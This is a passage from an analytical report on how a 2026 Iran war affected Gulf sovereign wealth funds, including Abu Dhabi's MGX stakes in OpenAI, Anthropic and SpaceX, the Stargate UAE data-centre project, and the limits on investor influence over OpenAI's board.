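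Growth forecasts are an imperfect guide to government revenue. They measure how much a country produces with price changes removed, so they leave out the gain from higher oil prices. A country could produce less and still collect more money, as long as its tankers could get out.

### Losses to governments and losses to funds

Lost exports hit a government's budget first. They affect its sovereign wealth fund only if the government then pays less into the fund, takes money out or tells the fund to invest differently.

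Suppose a government normally earns $100 billion from oil, spends $90 billion and puts the remaining $10 billion into its fund. War cuts its income to $80 billion and adds $5 billion of defence spending, which leaves it $15 billion short. If it borrows the $15 billion, the fund misses out on the usual $10 billion but keeps what it already owns. If it takes the money from the fund instead, the fund ends the year $25 billion smaller than it would have been without the war.

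Most Gulf governments could afford to borrow. They entered the war with low public debt and large surpluses from recent energy sales, according to Khaleej Times' *GCC stays steady as IMF, World Bank flag slowdown risks despite strong buffers*. The IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026) adds that the extra interest several countries in the wider region had to pay rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage point in March, then fell back after the April ceasefire. On $10 billion of new debt, one extra percentage point would cost $100 million a year. Bahrain was in a weaker position, with high debt and few foreign reserves, and an attack damaged its Sitra refinery.

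A longer war puts more pressure on Gulf states' savings. In December, *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf’s plans for life after oil* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, argued that the conflict was straining the reserves these states meant to use to adapt to a world that buys less oil. It also argued that the war was bringing that world closer by speeding up electrification. If that is right, the funds could face larger withdrawals just as their governments need the returns more. The Council on Foreign Relations also says the conflict is draining Gulf budgets.

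The funds can also lose money directly when the war hurts companies they own. L'imad, Abu Dhabi's newest state fund, owns the emirate's port operator and the airline Etihad, and the war disrupted shipping and air traffic. About 80 percent of the Saudi Public Investment Fund's portfolio is in Saudi Arabia. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), by contrast, has virtually no domestic holdings, according to AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*, an October analysis from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states. Closing the strait does little direct harm to ADIA's foreign shares and bonds.

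### The funds kept buying

The five biggest-spending funds in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar invested almost $26 billion between March and May, although investors abroad had expected the war to reduce the flow of Gulf money (Hancock, 2026, *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict would curtail the Gulf’s*). The funds' average pace was faster than in the five years before the war. Only the Qatar Investment Authority slowed down, by about $2 billion a quarter, which fits the damage to Qatar's economy.

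The $136 billion forecast for the full year is less certain. Gulf funds committed $53.9 billion in the first half, according to Zawya's *UAE’s Mubadala tops wealth funds with $15.2bln invested in H1 2026*, so they would have to invest about $82 billion in the second half to reach it. That probably depends on a few very large deals, such as Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, in which three Gulf funds were considering investing roughly $24 billion.

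These totals also count purchases without subtracting sales. If a fund sells $3 billion of shares to buy $3 billion of others, it has invested no additional money, but the total still rises by $3 billion. Strong dealmaking shows that the funds remained active, but it is weaker evidence that governments were still giving them new money.

Martin reports that nearly half of the Gulf funds' investment went to the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations finds that Gulf money still funds American AI projects, but "on tighter terms". This makes it easier to see why an Emirati group could help lead OpenAI's autumn round during the war.

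MGX could also draw on a $49 billion fund that it finished raising during the war. People familiar with the fund said this was the first time Abu Dhabi had raised outside money on such a scale, according to 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*. MGX set up the fund in 2024, so the war can't have been its original reason for seeking outside investors, but their commitments make MGX less dependent on Abu Dhabi's budget.

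### Did an Abu Dhabi fund sell shares because it needed cash?

On 28 May, the Chinese site Wallstreetcn claimed in a headline that an unnamed Abu Dhabi sovereign fund had run short of money and dumped billions of dollars of American shares. The fund is very likely Mubadala, which had started selling a block of shares in the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries two days earlier.

Mubadala raised about $1.8 billion by selling GlobalFoundries shares, according to *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares for $1.8 Billion* (2026), by its law firm, Cleary Gottlieb. Mubadala had already raised $1.2 billion from GlobalFoundries shares in March, for a total of about $3 billion.

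EnterpriseAM attributed the May sale to a rise in share prices and concluded that Mubadala was "not staging an exit". The fund sold at more than twice the March price and kept 73 percent of the company, down from 77 percent. An investor with plenty of cash might well sell a small part of a holding after its price doubled.

The March sale fits that explanation less well. At the May price, the same shares would have sold for more than $2.4 billion (calculated here), so Mubadala gave up a large gain by selling early. It may have needed cash in the first weeks of the war, or it may have planned the sale before the war began. A serious cash shortage is unlikely, because Mubadala increased its American shareholdings that quarter, according to EnterpriseAM.

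Mubadala also denied changing course. Bloomberg's *Iran War Tests Wall Street Firms’ Addiction to Mideast Money* (2026) reported that when investors asked about the war at a conference in May, Camilla Languille, who runs Mubadala's private equity investments, said "The strategy does not change." Mubadala has an interest in reassuring its partners, but its spending supports her statement. It had invested $26.2 billion by early October, more than any other Gulf fund.

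### Which changes of plan came from the war?

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund has made the clearest shift towards investing at home. In April it cut its target for investment abroad from 30 percent of its money to 20 percent. Its American shareholdings had fallen to $12 billion by the end of March, the lowest in five years. But they had been shrinking since the end of 2021, when they were worth $56.7 billion, and AGSI notes that the fund was rethinking its expensive building projects before the war. The war may have strengthened a policy the fund had already chosen.

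There is little evidence that Abu Dhabi has reviewed its foreign commitments because of the war. In June, Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs MGX, led a meeting that examined the first-quarter results of the emirate's biggest funds. The National's *Abu Dhabi reviews performance of sovereign wealth funds amid global economic shifts* (2026) presented the meeting as a response to wider economic change, and such reviews are routine.

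Press TV's *War on Iran threatens Persian Gulf states’ $4 trillion commitments to US* (2026) relayed a report that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE might put domestic spending ahead of nearly $4 trillion in economic commitments to the United States. Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster, and Iran has an interest in portraying America's Gulf allies as weakened, so the article is poor evidence of what the funds intend.

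Global SWF's Diego López took a similar but more cautious view, expecting a long war to slow investment abroad and send more capital to governments, domestic industry, aviation and defence, according to EnterpriseAM. In that case, the firm thought ADIA would probably move towards assets it could sell quickly, and Mubadala and L'imad might concentrate on supply chains and infrastructure.

L'imad's purchases in Abu Dhabi fit that prediction, although the war did not lead to the fund's creation. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* reported that L'imad took over ADQ, an older state fund, in January. The merger brought airlines, ports and power under one owner a month before the fighting began.

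ПРАЙМ links the August bid for AD Ports, the listed port operator, directly to the war. Buying out the other shareholders would give the government more control over an important logistics company and more freedom to make decisions while the conflict disrupts the strait. AGSI adds that L'imad plans to invest billions in port-related infrastructure outside the strait. Ports on the UAE's east coast are worth more when ships can't safely enter the Gulf, but new ones may take years to earn back their cost. Minority shareholders might object to waiting that long, which gives the government a reason to buy them out.

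The plan to take the power and water company TAQA private has no such stated link. TAQA might have to pay for new power supplies for data centres, and full state ownership could make that easier, but this is only a possible motive.

L'imad would spend less than the full valuations of AD Ports ($8.66 billion) and TAQA ($81 billion), because it has to pay only for the shares it doesn't already control. If outsiders owned a quarter of AD Ports, for example, their shares would cost about $2.2 billion. That money would go to the selling shareholders, so L'imad would still have to pay separately for any new port.

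### Stargate UAE

Bloomberg's August item named a second cost, the data centres and power supply that Gulf governments are building at home. The largest such project is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts of electrical power. At full size, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

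G42, one of MGX's founding partners, leads the project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt group of data centres that will cost $30 billion. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 agreed to build the site, and OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate it.

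No part of Stargate UAE was operating in early December. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, a G42 company, had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, one-fifth of the first phase, and was starting to test the equipment. The partners had planned to start using that capacity during 2026, so they had little time left.

MGX does not bear the $30 billion cost, and the Emirati state may not either. Khazna's role suggests that G42 is paying or borrowing for at least some of the construction. Another partner could own the chips, which can make up much of the cost of an AI data centre, and lenders could provide a large part of the rest. Reuters did not report how the partners would divide the cost.

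If every gigawatt costs the same, the first 200 megawatts would cost about $6 billion and the whole campus $150 billion (calculated here). The campus total is about three times the size of MGX Fund I, not counting any new power stations.

The UAE also promised to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States and to cut its AI ties with China, in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. In January 2025, OpenAI had named MGX as one of Stargate's first four equity investors, with SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI itself, but did not say how much MGX would invest.

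MGX's current role is less clear, because in September 2026 Reuters described Stargate as a joint venture of the other three companies. MGX may still have money in individual projects. Such an investment would use more of MGX's cash and give it a share in data centres, not more OpenAI stock.

### Attacks, new designs and delays

Iranian attacks in March damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Amazon and its insurers bear most of the repair costs, since the Gulf funds don't own those sites, but the attacks showed that data centres in the Gulf could become targets.

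In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and included a map of its supposed location. Two sources confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked during the war. Reuters did not report any damage to Stargate UAE.

The UAE is nevertheless changing its plans, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Officials first planned a single 10-square-mile campus. They now seem likely to spread most of the project over several sites, with some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones possibly inside mountains. The new plans also include air defences, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power.

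These changes will almost certainly raise the cost of each gigawatt, though Reuters couldn't establish by how much, or how long they would delay the work. If protection added 10 percent to the $150 billion estimate for the full campus, for instance, the extra cost would be $15 billion, nearly twice the high estimate of MGX's gain on its OpenAI shares between March and November.

The war appears to have had little effect on the first phase so far. Two sources expected it to go ahead with some added protection, and Khazna's progress supports that expectation. G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was proceeding as planned, but that it was continuously reviewing the details. The remaining 4 gigawatts are at greater risk of delay from the war because their sites and designs may still change.

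Even a short delay can be expensive for the owners of the buildings and chips. If the owners of Stargate UAE expect to earn 10 percent a year on $30 billion, each year without customers costs them $3 billion in lost returns. The loss could be larger because AI chips lose value as better ones appear.

### Why OpenAI's revenue doesn't pay the builders

OpenAI's revenue does not go directly to its shareholders. As a shareholder, MGX would receive cash only if OpenAI paid a dividend or if MGX sold its OpenAI shares. Neither is likely soon, given OpenAI's losses and its limits on private share sales.

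Mubadala's GlobalFoundries deal shows the advantage of owning listed shares. The fund started selling on 26 May and settled the trade two days later, which gave it about $1.8 billion to spend freely. MGX's OpenAI stake is probably worth several times as much, but MGX can't use it to pay a contractor at such short notice. It could try to borrow against the shares, but a lender would probably offer much less than their estimated value, and MGX would have to pay interest out of other income.

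OpenAI's growth can increase MGX's need for cash for a while, because the Emirati group has to keep investing to avoid dilution. The money it put into the autumn round could no longer be spent on data centres at home.

The gains and the bills also go to different organisations. The outside investors in MGX's fund are not obliged to finance Abu Dhabi's power supply. G42 has an interest in both the shares and the campus, but it would have to wait for MGX to sell shares and distribute the proceeds.

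OpenAI could send money to the Gulf more directly by paying to use data centres there. It would pay the data centres' owners out of its revenue, as an ordinary business expense, whether or not they held OpenAI shares.

### Would demand for computing make the Gulf sites more valuable?

This possible income is the best argument that OpenAI's growth will help the Gulf recover its building costs. OpenAI needs more computing as it gains customers, and it has committed to spend an estimated $665 billion on computing by 2030. In October, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services as Abu Dhabi*. These exports would travel by cable and need no tankers, which is an advantage for a country beside a blocked strait.

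Damage to other sites could also help, because customers who need computing nearby may pay more for a working site if Amazon's centres in the region can't provide their normal service. Emirati government agencies are likely customers because they have reasons to keep sensitive data in the country. But their payments would come from public money, so the country as a whole would earn less than it would from foreign customers.

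The argument is weaker for customers abroad. Companies can do much of their AI work in any country with enough chips and power, so stronger demand also makes data centres in Texas or Norway more valuable. A Gulf site competes with them but costs more to insure and protect. Cheap energy was the UAE's main advantage, and the savings from it would have to cover those extra costs.

Rising demand might not raise the rent quickly either. If OpenAI signs a ten-year lease at $1 billion a year and its revenue then doubles, the lease is safer because OpenAI can more easily afford it. But the owner still receives $1 billion a year until it signs a new lease or lets extra space.

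Higher demand for computing therefore probably makes the Gulf data centres more valuable, but they may still be worth less than they cost. In early December, Stargate UAE had no working capacity to sell. Once it has some, its earnings will depend on its contracts and on whether customers trust it to keep running during a war.

Abu Dhabi's stake in OpenAI and its data centres would also both depend on demand for AI. Growth at OpenAI would raise the value of MGX's shares in the company and give the campus a stronger tenant, but if that growth stalled, as it did in October and November, both investments would suffer. The data centres would therefore not protect the emirate from a bad year for AI.

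## How do the OpenAI stakes compare with Gulf stakes in its rivals?

MGX has probably made more on paper from Anthropic than from OpenAI. MGX's spokesperson put its Anthropic gain at about $20 billion when Anthropic listed in November 2026. Estimates of MGX's OpenAI stake imply a gain of roughly $5 billion to $17 billion at the autumn price (calculated here). Anthropic's shares also have a daily market price, although MGX probably can't sell most of its holding yet. The two companies compete for the same business customers, so an investor that owns both may lose on Anthropic some of what it gains from OpenAI's growth.

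### MGX's purchases of Anthropic and xAI

MGX already owned Anthropic shares when it joined the company's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced a post-money valuation of $380 billion for that round and named MGX as one of five co-leads, behind two lead investors. Two days earlier, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that MGX was discussing an investment of "hundreds of millions of dollars". Even an investment of $900 million would have been 3 percent of the round.

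MGX invested again in May, when Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. This time Anthropic (2026) listed MGX as a significant investor rather than a co-lead. That valuation was higher than OpenAI's (Fortune, 2026). MGX then bought more shares in Anthropic's stock-market listing, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Varghese.

MGX also joined a $20 billion round at xAI in January 2026, before xAI merged with SpaceX, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). The merger would normally have turned xAI shares into SpaceX shares. MGX's board discussed an investment in SpaceX in October, after SpaceX's listing, but the public accounts don't give its size or show whether all of it came from xAI.

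### Other Gulf holders

Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority as a significant investor in its February round but not in its May round. Neither announcement names a Saudi or Kuwaiti state fund, though both list only the larger investors. The Qatari fund, the Oman Investment Authority and Kingdom Holding all backed xAI in 2024 and should now own SpaceX shares if they kept their stakes.

The largest private holding that anyone in the Gulf has disclosed belongs to Hussain Sajwani, founder of the Dubai property group DAMAC. In 2024 DAMAC paid $50 million for about 1.67 million Anthropic shares that had belonged to FTX, a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. Anthropic must have split its shares since, because 1.67 million shares would have been worth only $162 million at the first day's closing price (calculated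 here).

Sajwani says his Anthropic stake, including later purchases, is worth about $3 billion. Forbes estimates $1.9 billion, and DAMAC hasn't published the size of the holding. Like MGX, Sajwani has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. He may own the OpenAI shares through a fund, as he does part of his Anthropic stake.

### Where the $20 billion comes from

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). The IPO was the largest on record, ahead of SpaceX's, according to AP's *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026). The shares closed that day at $97.17, the price MGX's spokesperson used to calculate its paper gain of about $20 billion.

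MGX disclosed neither the number of shares nor their cost, so outsiders can't check the $20 billion gain. The gain does imply a minimum stake, because the shares had to be worth at least $20 billion, or about 206 million shares at $97.17 each. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) cites the prospectus for a total of 13.4 billion shares, so MGX owned at least 1.5 percent of them (calculated here). If it had paid $5 billion in all, it would have owned about 1.9 percent.

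MGX's 2026 purchases probably don't explain a gain of this size. After dilution, each dollar invested in February was worth roughly $4.0 at the first-day close, and each dollar invested in May roughly $1.7 (calculated here). MGX would have had to invest almost $7 billion in February alone to gain $20 billion. An investment in the hundreds of millions would have gained less than $3 billion.

Most of the gain therefore probably comes from shares that MGX acquired before 2026, when Anthropic was much cheaper. For comparison, Forbes's figures imply that the shares Sajwani's DAMAC bought from FTX have grown to about 28 times their cost. About $740 million invested on the same terms would have gained $20 billion (calculated here). There is no evidence that MGX bought at that price, but its spokesperson told Bloomberg that investing over several rounds had kept its average entry valuation attractive,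 which fits an early purchase.

### The price since the listing

Anthropic's share price has swung widely since that first day. It fell below the $83 offer price on 24 November (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026), then recovered to a record close of $121.04 on 3 December (快科技, *Anthropic上演大反转*, 2026). The next morning it touched $124.17 and dropped to $114.44 within the first 17 minutes of trading (每日经济新闻, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*, 2026).

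| Date | Share price | MGX's paper gain |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | About $20 billion (stated by MGX) |
| 25 November, lowest price | $73.85 | About $15 billion (calculated here) |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | About $22 billion (calculated here) |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | About $25 billion (calculated here) |
| 4 December, early trading | $114.44 | About $24 billion (calculated here) |

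The calculated gains assume the minimum holding of 206 million shares. A larger holding would have swung more.

One reason for the swings is that few of the shares trade. The listing put 1.127 billion shares, or about 8.4 percent of the company, on the market, including extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Even MGX's minimum holding equals almost a fifth of that total (calculated here), so a large sale could push the price down.

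### When can MGX sell?

MGX probably can't sell most of its Anthropic shares yet. Anthropic's lock-up, the usual ban on sales by existing shareholders after a listing, ends in stages. According to MarketWatch, up to 303 million shares can be sold from 15 December, and up to 303 million more from 5 January. Another 353 million follow on 19 January, and the same number on 2 February. A further 1.7 billion follow two trading days after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, cites a summary in which the releases continue until November 2027.

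The published schedule doesn't list MGX's allowance. The lock-up covers about 15.5 billion shares, including those that options and convertible notes could create. If every holder could sell the same proportion, MGX could sell about 8 percent of its holding by 2 February, worth roughly $2 billion at the 3 December price (calculated here). MGX may already be able to sell the shares it bought in the listing, because lock-ups usually don't cover them.

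| Investor and company | Company's valuation at purchase | Latest valuation | Market price? | When a sale is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX, OpenAI | $157 billion to $852 billion, probably also $1.25 trillion | $1.25 trillion in November (reported) | No | Privately within OpenAI's limits; on the market perhaps in late 2027 |
| MGX, Anthropic | $380 billion, $965 billion and the listing price; earlier purchases unknown | $1.57 trillion on 3 December (market value) | Yes | Probably in stages from 15 December 2026 |
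| MGX, SpaceX (partly or wholly through xAI) | Unconfirmed | About $1.4 trillion in August (calculated here) | Yes | Depends on lock-up terms, which are unconfirmed |
| Qatar Investment Authority, Anthropic | $380 billion; other purchases unconfirmed | As above | Yes | Probably in stages from 15 December 2026 |
| Sajwani, Anthropic | $18 billion, then higher in later rounds | As above | Yes | Probably in stages from 15 December 2026 |

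Anthropic's market value comes from 第一财经's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026) and counts only existing shares. Valuations in private funding rounds usually count options and similar rights too. Including those, Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion on 3 December (calculated here from Lee's figures), about 75 percent more than OpenAI. The SpaceX figure is older and rougher. It comes from a 每日经济新闻 headline on 5 August, when a fall of almost 13 percent cut the company's value by $210 billion.

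### Is OpenAI growing at Anthropic's expense?

Bloomberg called OpenAI's results an indicator for regional funds, but their meaning depends on where the new revenue came from. If it came from companies that had never paid for AI before, OpenAI's growth was a good sign for Anthropic too. If it came from customers who switched from Anthropic, a fund that owns both gained on its OpenAI stake and lost on its Anthropic stake.

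Suppose a fund owns 1 percent of OpenAI and 1.5 percent of Anthropic, and investors value both companies at 20 times revenue. If customers who spend $1 billion a year move from Anthropic to OpenAI, OpenAI's value rises by $20 billion and Anthropic's falls by the same amount. The fund gains $200 million on its OpenAI stake and loses $300 million on its Anthropic stake. If the customers had been new to AI, the fund would have gained $200 million without the loss. These percentages are hypothetical but close to the estimates for MGX, so MGX could end up slightly worse off if OpenAI grows by taking customers from Anthropic. The Qatari fund would lose money on such a shift and has no known direct stake in OpenAI to offset the loss.

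The quarterly figures suggest that growth in the whole market mattered most over the summer.

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's share of the two (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion (calculated here) | 55% |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 37% |
| Third | $10 billion | $17 billion | 37% |

The two companies count some sales differently, so the percentages are only approximate, but the change from quarter to quarter is more reliable. OpenAI's share of their combined revenue fell sharply in the spring and then held steady. In the third quarter, which included the August run rate, combined revenue grew by almost half, and both companies grew at nearly the same rate. OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its rival's by $5.4 billion, so OpenAI could hardly have taken most of its added revenue from that rival.

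Some customers may still have switched. Anthropic's revenue grew about 46 percent in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI that quarter, partly because users disliked several Claude Opus models, Anthropic's Fable model had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was strong. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, which would slow Anthropic's growth even if no customers switched.

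OpenAI's price cuts in late July fit either explanation. Its run rate from business customers more than doubled that quarter. Lower prices may have drawn companies away from Anthropic, won back customers from cheap Chinese models, or persuaded companies to automate work that had been too expensive before. OpenAI also released new models that month, so the revenue figures don't show how much each factor contributed. A price war would be worse for MGX than customers switching from Anthropic to OpenAI, because Anthropic would have to charge less too and both of MGX's holdings could lose value.

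OpenAI's revenue then stalled in October and November, while Reuters' sources expected Anthropic to keep growing fast. If Anthropic was winning customers back from OpenAI, MGX's smaller holding was losing business to its larger one. MGX's directors don't seem to have treated this competition as a problem. At their October meeting, they noted strong revenue growth at both companies, according to Varghese.

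For MGX, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is a better indicator than OpenAI's alone. OpenAI's $40 billion revenue rate was good news in August mainly because Anthropic was also growing.

### What owning several rivals can't protect against

Owning competitors protects an investor against backing the wrong company, but not against a general fall in AI shares. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division have all lost more money than they have made, according to AP. OpenAI and Anthropic have also committed to buying huge amounts of computing. Lee cites a Fortune report on Anthropic's listing documents that puts its commitments at $657 billion, including $498 billion it can't cancel. Fortune estimated the cost at about $70 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. If demand for AI stopped growing, both companies would still owe most of the money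 they have committed.

The companies also depend on each other. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, and MGX's board noted in October that SpaceX's revenue from such leasing was growing faster. A bad year for Anthropic could therefore hurt SpaceX.

Share prices often moved together in the autumn. The October report about OpenAI's lower run rate pulled down shares in Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave in a single day. Technology shares fell again in early November after the American elections. By then, shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras had dropped sharply since its listing six months earlier, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) links Anthropic's fall in late November to a wider decline in technology shares, although Anthropic's shares recovered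 within days.

If OpenAI and Anthropic each lost 30 percent of their value, MGX and the investors in its funds would lose at least $9 billion to $15 billion on paper (calculated here from OpenAI's autumn price and Anthropic's 3 December price). MGX's stake in the data company Databricks and its data-centre venture with the French AI developer Mistral would offer little protection, because their value also depends on AI spending.

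## Do the stakes give Gulf governments a say in OpenAI?

MGX's shares give Abu Dhabi almost no formal power over OpenAI. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation chooses the company's directors, and none of the directors OpenAI has named represents MGX. Abu Dhabi probably has some informal influence, because OpenAI wants its money, data-centre sites and government contracts. Investors who objected to the price in the autumn round got OpenAI to lower it, but the reports don't identify MGX as one of them. No public evidence shows that a Gulf government has changed how OpenAI develops or releases its models.

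### Who chooses the board

The Foundation owned 26 percent of the company at the October 2025 restructuring, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft owned about 27 percent. Employees and other investors, including MGX, held the remaining 47 percent.

The Foundation controls OpenAI through special shares, called Class N common stock, that carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors. This control does not depend on its 26 percent stake. OpenAI confirmed the arrangement in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which it signed so that the state would not oppose the restructuring. The Foundation keeps this right for as long as it holds the Class N shares, even as new funding rounds reduce its percentage of the company.

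OpenAI also needs the Foundation's written approval to create most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on appointing directors. It couldn't promise MGX such a vote in return for a large investment unless the Foundation agreed. The Foundation could still appoint someone MGX suggested, since nothing in the agreement forbids that.

### What ordinary shareholders can do

Other shareholders can remove directors but can't choose their replacements. Removal takes a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). A group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, who criticised the restructuring, wrote the statement.

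MGX's votes would rarely matter in such a contest, because it holds only an estimated 0.5 to 2 percent of the company. After the March 2026 round, the Foundation owned roughly 22 percent and Microsoft about 23 percent (calculated here, assuming neither received many new shares). If the Foundation opposed a removal, about 85 percent of the other shares would have to support it. If Microsoft opposed it too, the removal would fail even if every other shareholder voted for it. Even if a removal succeeded, the Foundation would fill the vacancy.

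Delaware law also lets shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of a public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose. MGX would be at or below that threshold on its own, but it could join other investors. Once OpenAI's shares are listed, a holding worth $2 million would be enough.

Shareholders have the least power over safety. When directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release even if the company's risk rules would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally asked for delays to models twice, according to Not For Private Gain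 (2026).

These protections have weak points. Almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely supervising themselves. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director serve only on the Foundation's board, and by September it had not done so. The rule about ignoring investors' interests also covers only safety and security, so the board may consider investors' wishes when it decides where to build data centres, which governments to sell to or what to lobby for.

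A stock-market listing could change some of this. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's rights would remain in place after a listing.

### Does MGX have a board seat?

MGX has no known seat on OpenAI's board and no known right to send an observer to its meetings. The directors listed after the restructuring were Altman, the chair Bret Taylor and five others, none of them from MGX. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are OpenAI customers.

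The closest link is through another director, Adebayo Ogunlesi, a founder of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners. The firm belongs to BlackRock, which invests in data centres with MGX. BlackRock and MGX were among the buyers of Aligned Data Centers in a $40 billion deal, according to Newsio's *The Abu Dhabi investor that's funding AI while trying to save TikTok* (2025). This gives Ogunlesi a business connection to MGX but doesn't make him its representative.

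MGX takes board seats when it buys larger stakes. It owns 15 percent of TikTok's American venture, and its chief strategy and safety officer, David Scott, is one of the seven directors, according to UAE Preferred's *MGX joins Oracle and Silver Lake as managing investors in US TikTok*. OpenAI would have to list any MGX representative among its directors, and it lists none, which is strong evidence that MGX has no seat there.

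Large investors in private companies often negotiate the right to regular financial reports, so MGX may well receive more information about OpenAI's finances than the public does. The contracts usually stay private, which makes such rights hard to rule out. Access to OpenAI's technology would matter more, but nobody has reported that MGX has it.

### How the US government reviews foreign stakes

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases that might threaten national security. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and other departments take part. CFIUS can recommend that the president block a deal or undo one that has already closed, according to a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). It can also allow a deal on conditions, such as requiring an American security officer or the sale of sensitive assets.

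CFIUS can review any purchase that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. It can also review a much smaller stake if the business handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, as OpenAI probably does. Its authority over these smaller stakes depends on the rights that come with the shares.

| Foreign purchase in a sensitive American business | Can CFIUS review it? |
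|---|---|
| 1% with a board seat or an observer | Yes |
| 1% with access to unpublished technical information | Yes |
| 1% with a role in important decisions about the technology or data | Yes |
| 2% with none of these rights | Normally not |
| 25% or more of the votes, bought by a state-controlled investor | Yes, and the parties must usually notify it in advance |

Ordinary financial reports don't count as technical information. If MGX has only shares, a small vote and these reports, the committee may not be able to review its OpenAI stake. Most of the rights that would give MGX real influence over OpenAI would also let the committee review the stake, so MGX has a good reason not to ask for them.

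MGX's repeated purchases complicate this a little. Some investors buy passive shares first, then notify CFIUS before acquiring further rights. Covington (2023), a law firm, warned that new CFIUS guidance had made this approach less certain when both steps belong to one transaction. If MGX obtained extra rights in a later round, CFIUS might therefore look at its earlier purchases too.

There is no public record of a CFIUS review of MGX's OpenAI shares, but the committee keeps its cases confidential and publishes only combined figures. It may have cleared the shares, imposed conditions or never looked at them.

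In 2023, CFIUS forced Saudi Aramco's venture capital firm to give up its stake in an AI chip start-up that Altman had backed, according to Semafor's *Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals*. American policy has since become friendlier to Gulf money. The Treasury is developing a faster process for large repeat investors, after Gulf funds complained that reviews were slow and hard to understand. The faster process won't exempt anyone from review, according to Dechert's *FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

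### Can an investor gain influence without votes?

OpenAI loses money, so it has to keep raising more from the few investors who can supply billions of dollars at a time. Any of them can decline to join the next round, which gives OpenAI's managers a reason to please even those investors who never ask for anything.

In a July 2025 message to staff that Wired obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that the implicit promise of money in later funding rounds could give Gulf investors "soft power" over the company. He still favoured accepting purely financial investments from them, and in February 2026 Anthropic named MGX as a co-lead of its funding round.

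Funders have shaped OpenAI before. SoftBank's 2025 deal made $20 billion of its $40 billion investment conditional on the restructuring, and OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent, which gave Microsoft considerable leverage over the terms (*OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* describes both). But MGX has probably invested much less than $20 billion in total, and no one has reported a similar condition on its money.

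MGX's leverage has also varied from round to round. OpenAI could probably have replaced MGX's small part of the March 2026 round easily. In the autumn, however, the Emirati group was expected to be the largest investor in a round that OpenAI struggled to fill, and it could put its money into Anthropic instead. If Abu Dhabi has ever had real influence over OpenAI, it was probably during that autumn round.

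### What happened in the autumn

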